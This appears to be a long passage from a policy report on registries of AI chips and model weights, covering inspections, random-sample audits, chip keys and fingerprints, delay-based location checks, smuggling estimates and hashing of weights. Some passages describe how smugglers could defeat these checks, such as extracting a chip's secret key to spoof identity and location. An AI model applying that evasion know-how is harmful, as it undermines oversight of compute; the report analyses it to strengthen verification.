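Enforcement matters as much as the registry's design. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the American bank-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### Repair, loss and destruction

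Under OHGOOD, owners would report chips that were lost, stolen, destroyed or damaged beyond use. An owner who had sold a hundred chips illegally could claim that they burned out, so a report of many such chips might prompt an investigation. Large reports should be rare, according to the proposal, because the chips are valuable and a company that upgrades usually sells its old ones. Intelligence agencies are an exception, since they may destroy hardware to protect any secrets left in its memory.

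The treaty draft is stricter. It counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. The owner may destroy the chip only under supervision and by an approved method, and a destruction certificate goes on file. The draft also bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission, because a workshop could otherwise rebuild working chips from ones recorded as destroyed.

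Neither design deals properly with repairs. When a customer returns a faulty chip, the manufacturer may send a different one and later sell the repaired original to someone else. The registry would have to record that the first chip had moved without being sold, that a second had replaced it, and eventually that the first had a new owner. OHGOOD has no separate procedure for repairs. Read literally, the treaty draft would require 14 days' notice and approval for each faulty chip sent away, because its only exception is for safety or security emergencies. That rule would soon become unworkable in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. A standing permission for repairs would solve the problem if it set a deadline for the chip's return.

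### OHGOOD's exemptions, deposit and publicity

OHGOOD would cover chips that could feasibly contribute significantly to training a high-risk model. Some chips would be borderline, such as powerful graphics cards that also run video games. Leaving them out would make the scheme easier to agree on. But the registry could easily drop a type of chip later, whereas tracing chips that had already been sold would be much harder.

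The proposal would stop tracking a chip once it reaches a low-risk buyer. The decision would depend on the type of chip, the number bought and what the seller knows about the buyer, including unusual payment methods or recent bulk purchases of memory and network cards. The registry would record that the chip had left, along with something like the retailer's order number. An AI developer who later bought the chip second-hand would have to register it again. People who buy a card for gaming would not be tracked, but a patient buyer could collect chips through many small purchases, so OHGOOD would audit retailers that release large quantities.

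The manufacturer would pay a refundable deposit on each chip, perhaps 5 per cent of its cost, to encourage accurate records. The registered owner would get the money back in five equal yearly payments. For an H100 at its release price of $34,000, the deposit would be $1,700 and each payment $340. If random checks found false entries, the owner would lose part of the deposit. If nobody claimed a payment, officials would know which chip to ask about and who had it last.

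Only one link in the supply chain would have to agree to the deposit, so it could start before any treaty. But it would do little to deter smuggling, because anyone who could sell a chip in China for 10 per cent more than its normal price would willingly forfeit a 5 per cent deposit. The deposit is better suited to companies that would otherwise neglect their paperwork. It would also make chips harder for start-ups to afford, a drawback acknowledged in the proposal.

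The proposal sets out four levels of access to the record:

- each government sees only the chips in its own country
- all governments that have joined a treaty see everything
- approved outside organisations can also apply, much as researchers apply for access to census data
- everyone can see everything

The proposal recommends starting with a public record. This would make it harder to hide dangerous uses of chips, let researchers study who has computing power, and earn more trust than a secret record. It also wouldn't need to be guarded against leaks. The proposal points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already publishes the locations of member states' nuclear reactors.

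The comparison with reactors works better for chip owners than for those who rent chips. A reactor is a large building that everyone nearby knows about, but competitors could use a public list of rentals to see when a developer was preparing a major training run. The proposal warns that thieves could combine the record with ship and aircraft tracking to find valuable shipments, and that a country might rush to catch up if it saw how far behind it was. It suggests delaying publication or withholding sensitive details. These measures would help against thieves, but a government could not take back published information or control what anyone did with it.

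### The treaty draft's register

The treaty's register covers groups of chips with more combined capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, have fast data links between them or work together on a task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be at the limit, and a third in the same building would put all 24 chips on the register.

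Scher and colleagues derive the limit from their rules on training. Their draft would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. At half of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first figure and two years to reach the second, so someone with a small unregistered group could break the approval rule quite easily but would need years to break the ban. Below the limit, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, and Scher and colleagues chose not to require registration of every loose chip.

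Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find all the groups above the limit, bring them into declared facilities and submit its register. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. For each group, the register would list:

- the location
- the type and number of chips
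- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available
- the connections between the chips

Governments would submit an updated register at least every 90 days. The register leaves out the owner, which is the main thing OHGOOD records. OHGOOD would leave precise locations to a later stage. Each choice suits its purpose. An inspector counting chips needs an address and a description of the hardware, but doesn't need to know who owns the chips.

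The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could change the limit of 16 immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The same power would cover the limits on training and the boundaries of banned research. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

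Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower limit. If the Director-General adopted it in an emergency, a laboratory with two eight-chip servers would then have to declare them. The 30-day rule means neither country could be bound for long by a change it opposed, but the clause does not prevent the Director-General from making the same change again after it lapses.

### How soon the parts could be ready

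*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mechanisms that governments could combine in different ways. It rates the feasibility of each and estimates how long it would take to design and deploy. A rating of "high" means that no major technical obstacle is known, and "medium" means that some invention is needed but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

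| Building block | What it would help confirm | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | What owners have declared | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and monitoring of chip factories | That factories report their full output | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips by identifier in data centres | That declared chips are present | High | Under 1 year |
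| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | That chips do not leave unnoticed | High | Under 2 years |
| A secure identity for each chip | That a chip is not a substitute | High | 1–3 years |
| Tracking of raw materials and components | That nobody is making chips secretly | Medium | 1–3 years |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart, who compiled the catalogue, have low confidence in most of them. The order of the measures is still informative. The quickest ones rely on people entering buildings and counting what is inside, so the main obstacle is getting permission to enter. Funding could be another obstacle in the United States. Convergence Analysis concluded that a president could order the Commerce Department to set up a registry, but that the bureau responsible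 was badly underfunded and only Congress could normally give it more money.

### Checking the record by random sample

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips in a data centre and 50 are missing. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random and ask to see those chips, each missing chip has a 97 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The probability that all 50 are left out is roughly 0.97 to the power of 50, or 22 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 78 per cent chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing.

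In general, if N is the number of registered chips, m the number missing and n the number checked, the probability of finding at least one is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

The exact formula is 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here it gives almost the same answer. Rearranging the approximation gives the sample needed for a chosen probability:

n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/m))

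The fewer chips are missing, the larger the sample has to be:

| Missing from 10,000 | Sample for a 78% chance | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 580 |
| 25 | 590 | 1,130 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 7,800 | 9,500 |

If the same 50 chips stayed missing, repeating the check would raise the probability of detecting at least one of them from 78 per cent with one sample of 300 to about 99 per cent with three separate samples.

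In a large registry, the chance that a sample of a given size will reveal missing chips depends on the share missing. If 5,000 were missing from a million, a sample of 300 would again have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. This supports Belfield's view that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion on the scale needed for frontier training. A sample of only about 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching anyone who secretly removed 5 per cent of a country's chips.

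Inspectors would have a much harder task under the treaty draft, because a hidden group of 17 H100s would break its rules. If those 17 came from a country with a million registered chips, inspectors would have to check about 160,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one was missing. They could not enforce a limit that low by random sampling, so the coalition would have to rely on monitored entrances, informants and intelligence.

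A missing chip might be away for repair, or its entry might contain a typing error, so inspectors would need to follow up each case before concluding that the owner had done something wrong. They would have to choose the sample on the spot so that the owner could not borrow chips from another site. They would also need to be able to recognize a real chip, because replicas like those alleged in the New York case could carry the right serial numbers.

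## How can an entry be tied to a real chip, and what would the registry miss?

A registry entry is only as reliable as its link to a piece of hardware. A printed serial number is the weakest link because anyone can peel it off and stick it onto something else. In the New York case, this was allegedly done with a hair dryer. Stronger links rely on something inside the chip that its owner cannot easily copy or move. But even with a perfect link, officials would learn nothing about chips that were never registered.

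### A secret key inside the chip

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips contain a secret key. The manufacturer would file the matching public key in the chip's registry entry. An inspector would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with its secret key, and the inspector would check the signature against the public key on file. This is a simple form of attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity or state. Replaying an earlier reply would not work because the number is different each time, and a replica without the key could not produce a valid signature.

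The key belongs to a feature called Confidential Computing, which protects customers' data on rented machines. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the feature to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler has. They say that focused ion beams, which can cut into a circuit, and laser scanning microscopes might be used to extract the key. A smuggler who succeeded could put the key into another machine, leave that machine in the registered data centre to respond to checks in the chip's place, and ship the real chip to China.

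If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat this work for each one. That makes the attack unattractive to someone moving thousands of servers, but a government that wanted to hide a few hundred chips might find it worthwhile. Protection against such well-resourced attackers is an unsolved problem, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

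### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

Manufacturing leaves small differences between any two chips. Laor and colleagues showed in *DRAWNAPART* (2022) that a website could use these differences in graphics processors to tell apart devices that otherwise looked identical, which they presented as a threat to privacy. Tee and Happel want to use the same kind of difference to identify AI chips without relying on a stored key.

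One program makes the processing units inside a chip try to read and increase a shared counter at the same time. Some units reach it slightly sooner than others, and the order differs from chip to chip, so the program records the order over many rounds as the chip's fingerprint. The checker also sends a number called a seed, which determines which part of each unit is used and how long it waits. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. Without the seed, an owner could record one fingerprint, move the chip and send the recording whenever the checker asked.

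Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip. They used eight of the ten runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. From a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified every chip correctly, and the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval was 98.5 per cent.

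A large data centre has tens of thousands of chips, so a test of 24 is very small. Tee and Happel do not yet know whether the fingerprints would remain distinct among far more chips, or whether they would stay the same after a chip is moved, restarted or run at a different temperature. An owner might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip.

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which also makes it difficult to use the fingerprint to help establish location. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel to a chip more than 4,000 kilometres further away and back. The program would have to be much quicker, or extremely hard to speed up.

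The method also moves the secret from the chip to the registry. Officials could use each seed only once, so they would need to store unused seeds with their expected fingerprints, and a thief who stole that list could pass the checks without having the chip. One check a week for five years would use 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, recording the fingerprints would take about 100 minutes per chip before it left the factory.

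### Seals, enclosures and inspectors

A seal can show whether someone has opened a server or removed a chip since the last inspection. The IAEA has long used metal seals with random marks on the inside. Inspectors photograph the marks before using a seal and compare them with the photograph when they retrieve it. If an inspector checked a chip's serial number and sealed the server, an intact seal could show a year later that the same chip was still inside. A technician who opened the server to replace a fan could cause a false alarm, so the registry would need a record of repairs.

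One stronger design, a proposal described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second processor that checks everything passing in or out. A single enclosure is easier to protect than security circuits scattered across the chip, but one successful break-in would defeat it. Nobody has published an answer to how much the second processor would slow the AI chip down.

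Ansari, who wrote that assessment, argues that such hardware should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, and need not be impossible to break into. This is a sensible standard for a registry. A government laboratory could probably open almost any enclosure with enough time and money, but doing so without leaving a trace would be much harder. The standard assumes that someone will inspect the hardware.

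Inspection is the strongest way to tie an entry to a chip because an inspector can combine the other methods. The inspector chooses a server, watches staff switch it on, connects directly to it and has the chip sign a fresh random number. The non-working replicas in the New York case would have failed this test at once. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) mentions that a broker has since pleaded guilty in the $2.5 billion case.

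Inspection also works in data centres kept offline for security, which is why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses the Chip Security Act's option of periodic audits.

### How a delayed reply limits a chip's location

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so several proposals would check a chip's location remotely between visits. Brass and Aarne set out the main method in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One use they mention is checking a chip against a registry of locations. The check has four steps:

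1. Officials choose a landmark, a server whose position they know and trust.
2. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be.

The greatest possible distance is

d = v × (t − p) / 2

where t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, p is the shortest time in which the chip could produce its signature, and v is the speed of the signal. Dividing by two allows for the journey there and back.

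Suppose the reply takes 20 milliseconds and the time for signing is negligible. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is within 3,000 kilometres. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 2,000 kilometres. The larger figure is safer because a cheat could use a radio link, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

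An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so even at the speed of light, a chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. A computer left in Kuala Lumpur to relay the messages would not help, because they would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. To reply sooner, the computer would have to sign the reply itself, which requires the chip's secret key. An owner who has extracted that key can defeat both the location check and the identity check.

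A slow reply does not show that a chip has moved. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could take 20 milliseconds to reply because the line is busy or the signal takes an indirect route. That reply would rule out Beijing, but not the Chinese island of Hainan, some 1,900 kilometres away. To rule out Hainan, the reply would have to reach the landmark in under about 12 milliseconds. A nearby landmark makes this easier, and replies to several landmarks confine the chip to the area where their circles overlap.

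El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares the proposed system to Apple's Find My. The comparison helps explain the system's purpose but overstates its precision. Find My can show a lost phone on a street map, but a delay check can at best confirm that a chip is in the right region. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

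Hoefer argues in Tech Policy Press that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. Occasional delay checks would need much less. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated them on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers. It cites IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus a firmware update costing perhaps less than $1 million. These figures exclude the cost of staff to follow up failed checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say Alphabet already uses something similar for its own AI chips across its data centres.

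Officials could spend most of their time following up failed checks, since a chip that is switched off or in a warehouse cannot reply. Epoch AI notes in its account of chip ownership that delivered chips can take weeks or months to go into operation, so many honest owners would have chips that did not reply. If 1 per cent of a million registered chips failed to reply in a given week, officials would have 10,000 cases to follow up, and a smuggler's chips could be among them. A registry would need a deadline after which a missing reply led to an inspection, and a way for owners to declare stored chips beforehand.

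### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had built its own version of the delay check and demonstrated it privately, but had not released it. Customers could choose to install the software, which would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with servers run by Nvidia. The company planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking for ways to include the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

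A year later, the product is no longer optional for some customers. Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which fits the description of the earlier product. The requirement does not cover companies that run chips mainly for their own use, or any customer inside the United States.

A registry could use the software but should not rely on it alone. A customer who has already received the chips can leave it switched off, and Nvidia would then receive no reports from them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results. The Vanguard USA quotes a company spokesperson calling smuggling "a nonfactor". Officials would be in a stronger position if they ran some of the landmarks themselves and received the chips' signed replies directly.

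### How many chips have a known owner

All of these checks start from a registered chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examine the chips that might escape registration in *How to Catch a GPU*. They wanted to know at what size of data centre the enforcement of an AI treaty would fail. They report that of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million could be traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

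The 15.7 million chips were "traced" to their buyers through estimates, not by following each chip. Koopmanschap and Barten took the figures from Epoch AI, which starts with the chip vendors' reported revenue and divides the chips among large customers using company statements, press reports and analysts' estimates. The resulting statistical model gives a rough count of the chips Microsoft owns, but doesn't show which ones they are or where they are. A registry would have to start with much better information.

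The unit is also doubtful, because Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but the number appears to be Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 per cent of its cumulative total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other" owners, and corrected the error on 15 April 2026. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected figures, the correction would reduce the remainder without a named owner from 4.5 million to about 3.5 million.

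Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A registry could therefore cover most of that capacity with accurate reports from these five American companies. Their reports would help greatly to inform policy but much less to catch smugglers, who are likely to be among the smaller owners.

Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held about 15 per cent of the total. By September 2026 it had raised this to an estimated 44 per cent, at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. It used satellite images, permits and other public documents, so a government that can demand answers should be able to do better.

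The total is growing quickly too. Epoch AI reports on its AI chips page that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025. If the stock has also grown 2.5-fold this year, it will reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. At that rate, each year's sales exceed everything sold before, so each year of delay in starting a registry would more than double the number of chips that owners would later have to register. For the same reason, a registry that recorded every new chip at the factory would soon cover most of the world's capacity, even if it never included older ones.

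### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

To find chips that owners do not declare, officials would have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how easy data centres of different sizes would be to spot, using manufacturers' reference designs, statistics on American commercial buildings and an earlier test of satellite detection. They found that cooling equipment was the main sign of a data centre.

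| Size in H100-equivalents | Power for H100s | Visible from outside | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building | Few buildings of that size; by power use alone, a factory or cryptocurrency mine |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized business premises |

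Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much less so below that. In the satellite test, a program written by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample for setting a boundary. They acknowledge that their figure rests on this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

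The boundary also depends more on power than on computing capacity. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100 but uses only about 1.4 times the power, so a 10-megawatt building full of B200s would hold closer to 18,000 H100-equivalents. Each more efficient generation of chips will raise the capacity that someone could keep below the boundary.

All this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the chips. An owner who wanted to hide them might put them in a factory that already used a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. They describe their analysis of concealment as incomplete, and they leave out gaming cards, ordinary processors, and the legal and commercial obstacles to searching for data centres.

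A facility with a thousand H100s would be well below the boundary, and satellite images would probably not reveal it. Those chips could still perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The treaty draft's ban on training runs begins at that point. For an agreement with limits this low, searching for undeclared chips later is a poor substitute for recording chips when they are made.

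### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips are a particular problem for a registry because their last recorded holder may be a shell company that no longer exists. The most carefully documented estimate of how many there are is still Epoch AI's, which is 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is about 466,000 physical chips, because many of them were newer and faster than the H100.

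Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of the estimate. To estimate a total from these known cases, Epoch AI assumed that about 25 per cent of smuggling is discovered, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. After allowing for false or exaggerated allegations, it arrived at a median of about 530,000.

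A separate calculation started instead from the sellers of smuggled chips inside China. Multiplying the likely number of sellers by the amount each one handled, then adding an allowance for chips that bypass them, gave about 700,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the two results are similar, but both rely heavily on press investigations, and some of the same chips probably appear in both.

Earlier estimates were similar. Grunewald and Fist at the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. Customs data also suggest that the trade is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. However, the research group C4ADS (2026) could document only 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam,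 India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in all.

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, which would be between 2.1 and 3.8 million H100-equivalents. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses two independent calculations to estimate that all the computing capacity available to China, including chips it rents abroad, is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

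The discrepancy may come from the conversion. Tom's Hardware assumed that the 1.5 gigawatts referred to the chips alone, but a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. If SemiAnalysis counted the power of whole data centres, the range would fall to between 1.1 million and 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which overlaps the upper part of Epoch AI's range (up to 1.6 million). SemiAnalysis may also have included chips smuggled in 2026. It has not published the number of chips behind its estimate, so Epoch AI's is still the better one to use, though the true number may well be towards the top of Epoch AI's range.

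Nvidia gives a far lower figure. Its spokesperson said the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", The Vanguard USA reports. That figure covers only what has reached the courts, so it does not contradict the larger estimates. The court figures themselves measure different things. The $2.5 billion in the New York indictment is what the intermediary bought, while the shipments to China that prosecutors specifically describe were worth at least $510 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*.

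In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet. The pages showed each chip's model and unique identifier, and their addresses appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that the operators could have routed their traffic through China from elsewhere, and that the finding did not prove a breach of export controls. Without a registry, an investigator would have to ask Nvidia and search its distributors' sales records to learn who had bought the chips. If a registry had held the identifiers, officials could have looked up each chip's last recorded owner that day and asked to see the chips.

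## How can model weights be registered when they can be copied and changed?

A file of weights has no equivalent of the secret key that lets a chip prove its identity, and anyone who has the file can copy or change it. The two leading proposals for national model registries avoid this problem by recording facts about a model and leaving the weights with the developer. A government could use such a registry to learn who has built which models, but it would need a hash, a fingerprint or a watermark to recognise a model that turned up somewhere else.

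### Two proposals for a national registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed registering models slightly more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce. They would not hand over the weights or the data, and registration need not impose any other duties. Hadfield and her co-authors expected most companies to comply, which would let the authorities look harder at the few that did not.

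A threshold based on capability requires someone to test every model that might exceed it. McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, relied mainly on numbers a year later. In their example, a model would qualify if it met any one of four conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens (words or parts of words)
- it uses at least 10^12 of its weights at a time when running
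- its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or has been shown to make dangerous work in that subject easier

The high-risk subjects are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyber-attacks, and an AI system's ability to copy or improve itself. The numbers exclude every model released before January 2024, and under the proposal regulators would keep revising them. Even the fourth condition would not cover AlphaFold 2, because it needed too little computation.

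McKernon and colleagues chose public release as the deadline for registering a model. They considered an earlier deadline, like the one American regulators set for drugs entering clinical trials, but decided that early filings would be unreliable and would burden companies that develop many models they never release. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if its weights leak. Under their deadline, a company that kept its best model for its own use would not have to register it.

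One name can cover many models. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI announced it and has since grown to at least fifty. The proposal would let a developer register a family and file full details only for its most capable members. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20 per cent in size, training compute or training data. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. Taken literally, this lets a developer enlarge a model by 19 per cent three times, for a total increase of 69 per cent, without a full filing. Two other rules limit this problem. Developers would have to check their entries twice a year, and a version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

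Only approved officials could read the entries, while the public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model. McKernon and colleagues worry that competitors could use the technical details and that criminals could learn from the safety tests what a model can be made to do.

### A duty to use only registered models

Both proposals would make customers help enforce the registry. Under the 2023 version, deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal. McKernon and colleagues compare this to American pharmacies, which must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. The registry would give each model an identifier and a digital certificate, like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. The duty would begin six to twelve months after the registry opened, and businesses that ignored it would face fines.

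McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting individual users. They expect the pressure to come from companies that build AI into phones, search engines and other software. The duty applies only to models above the thresholds, and a customer usually cannot tell how much computation went into an unregistered model, so a careful company would ask the developer to guarantee in the contract that its model was registered or exempt. The government would need fewer inspectors because these companies would share the work of enforcement.

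The duty also makes removal from the registry a severe penalty, because an official could take a product off the market by removing its entry. The law would therefore have to state the grounds for removal precisely. Hadfield and colleagues list removal as the minimum punishment for inadequate or deceptive filings. McKernon and colleagues would instead fine the developer a percentage of its turnover.

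A certificate can name a model but cannot show which model is answering. A cloud company could display the certificate of a registered model while running a cheaper or altered one, and its customers would see only text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to check. One of the most practical is to repeat the request. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A checker who has the registered weights can run the same request with the same seed, and should get almost exactly the same words if the registered model gave the original answer.

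Token-DiFR, a method of this kind, can detect when a provider has substituted a copy compressed to four bits per weight. After 300 tokens, it ranks the compressed copy's output as more suspicious than an honest provider's output more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A cryptographic proof that the right weights produced the text would be stronger, but producing one for a model on the scale of LLaMA 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Repeating the request is much faster, but the checker needs the weights, so in practice it has to be the developer or an auditor working on the developer's premises.

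### What a hash recognises

Neither proposal requires a hash of the weights. Adding one would take developers very little time. At 1.5 gigabytes a second, a computer would hash a terabyte of weights in about 11 minutes. A training platform can also do the hashing for the developer. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits a training job to a platform, which records hashes of the data and the finished model and signs the record. Anyone who later has a copy of the model file can submit it for comparison with the recorded hash.

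An exact copy will match the registered hash whatever its name and wherever it came from, but even a slightly different one will not. For example, a computer stores a weight of 0.1 as 3DCCCCCD in a standard 32-bit format and as 3DCD in a 16-bit format common in AI. A model converted in this way behaves almost identically, but its file is half as long and has an unrelated hash. Companies routinely reduce the precision of weights (quantization) so that a model can run on cheaper hardware.

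Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, also produces a new hash, because it shifts many of the weights slightly. Even saving the same numbers in a different order would change the hash, so a registry would have to prescribe a standard layout. A thief could avoid a match by changing a single weight out of a trillion. The hash is much more useful to honest people, who can use it to check that a model is genuine. For example, a bank that downloads a model can confirm that it has the registered version and not a tampered one.

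Suppose a developer registers a hash on 1 March and produces the matching file in June. The file must have existed by 1 March if the registry's date is reliable, which depends on the log that holds the hashes.

A matching hash does not show that the developer trained the model, that the model is safe or that no other copy exists. If a thief altered one weight and registered the result before the victim registered anything, the thief would have the earlier date. A developer could also register hashes of fifty versions and later reveal only the version that did best in a safety test. To prevent that, the registry would have to require a test result for every hash, or at least count the hashes that a developer never explains.

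### Lists of checkpoints

Someone who steals a finished model usually lacks the intermediate versions, called checkpoints, that the developer saved during training. The developer can register a signed list of the checkpoints' hashes as training proceeds. In a dispute, the developer could then produce the checkpoints that match those hashes.

The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) begins with one hash covering the list of training documents, along with a commitment to the random starting weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, it adds the documents used, the latest test results and a commitment to the new weights. These entries make later changes to the record detectable, but they do not show that the developer trained the model as described, because the developer could leave a batch of documents off the list from the beginning.

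Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close this gap by repeating a random part of the work. Their program records a short summary of the weights before and after every training step, along with a hash of the data. It then repeats about 1 per cent of the steps and checks that each gives the recorded result. If this were the only check, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps would be

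P = 1 − 0.99^k

A developer who falsified one step would have a 1 per cent chance of being caught. The chance rises to 63 per cent for 100 false steps and 95 per cent for 300. Liu and Sharma's tests detected inserted, removed and substituted data with near certainty in amounts that other research has found are enough to corrupt a model.

Training a model with two billion weights, the largest that Liu and Sharma tested, took at most 19 per cent longer with the program running. A model with a trillion weights is 500 times as large. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a disguised program running on its own computers. This may be acceptable for Liu and Sharma's purpose, which is to make published research easier to trust, but it is a strong assumption to make about a company or government with billions of dollars at stake.

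Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust that program. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that connects the hash of a fine-tuned model to the hash of the model it started from. An honest company could then register its new version as a descendant of the old one, even though the two hashes look unrelated. For training a large model from scratch, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) concludes that proving every step is impractical with current techniques. It instead proves a claim about one checkpoint, such as how well it performs on a test, without revealing the weights. A longer training run doesn't make the proof slower to check, but the proof doesn't show whether undeclared data went into the model.

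### Fingerprints that survive changes

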